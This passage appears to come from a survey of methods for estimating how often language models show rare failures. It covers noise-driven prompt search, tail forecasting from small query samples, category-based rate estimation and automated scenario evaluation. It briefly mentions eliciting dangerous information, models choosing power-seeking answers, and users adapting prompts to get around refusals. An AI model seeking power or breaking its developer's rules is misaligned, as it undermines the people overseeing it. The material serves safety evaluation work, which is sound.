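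Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) return to Gaussian noise in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method, RARETRAP, turns a short noise vector into one point per word position in another model's embedding space, then picks the nearest token to each point. Subset simulation can then search the noise for prompts that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations, which is enough for only a rough estimate of the rate. By the subset simulation formula used earlier, the error at a rate of one in 1,000 would be larger than the rate itself.

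The distribution is exact and reproducible, but the mapping does not ensure that neighbouring tokens form a sentence. Changing the embedding model also changes the distribution and the estimated rates. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from an ordinary sample of queries and extrapolate to a larger one. For each query they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a response shows the behaviour. A query can have a p of one in 10,000 even if every response anyone has seen was harmless. They convert p to a score,

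ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, among the riskiest queries, the score exceeded by one query in n follows a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a p of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a p of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

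Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

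They also tried 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model before customers use it, for jobs such as sales or medical advice. They forecast the highest probability of the model choosing a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, rising to 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had pushed that probability above one half.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample. This was true in the experiments because a language model wrote both sets, but real users change their habits, and some adapt their prompts to get around refusals. The method also assumes that the straight-line trend continues, so it would miss a failure that depends on a kind of query absent from the sample. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation has the opposite weakness, since it can find failures too rare ever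 to come up in use, though it can miss others.

### From one prompt to a kind of prompt

A user is very unlikely to type any exact 30-word prompt, even for an ordinary request, so a prompt's probability can't show whether a failure matters. Rahn and colleagues therefore search for categories of query that make a model break its developer's rules for how it should behave. They look for categories general enough to appear in real use but specific enough to cause the failure reliably.

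An evaluator with access to real prompts can estimate how often a failure occurs by multiplying a category's share of those prompts by the model's failure rate within the category. Suppose one real prompt in 10,000 belongs to the category, and the model fails on 1% of those. These failures then occur once in a million prompts. An evaluator would need about three million responses to see one by plain sampling, but only about 300 if all the prompts came from the category. A classifier can measure the category's share of past prompts without running the tested model.

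The evaluator has to draw the 300 prompts from real use. If a language model writes them, the 1% applies only to the kinds of prompts that model produces for the category. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) calls for the same caution, because it measures how often and how severely a behaviour appears across scenarios that it generates automatically. Those frequencies are useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but to estimate a rate for users, the evaluator also needs to know how often similar scenarios arise in real use.
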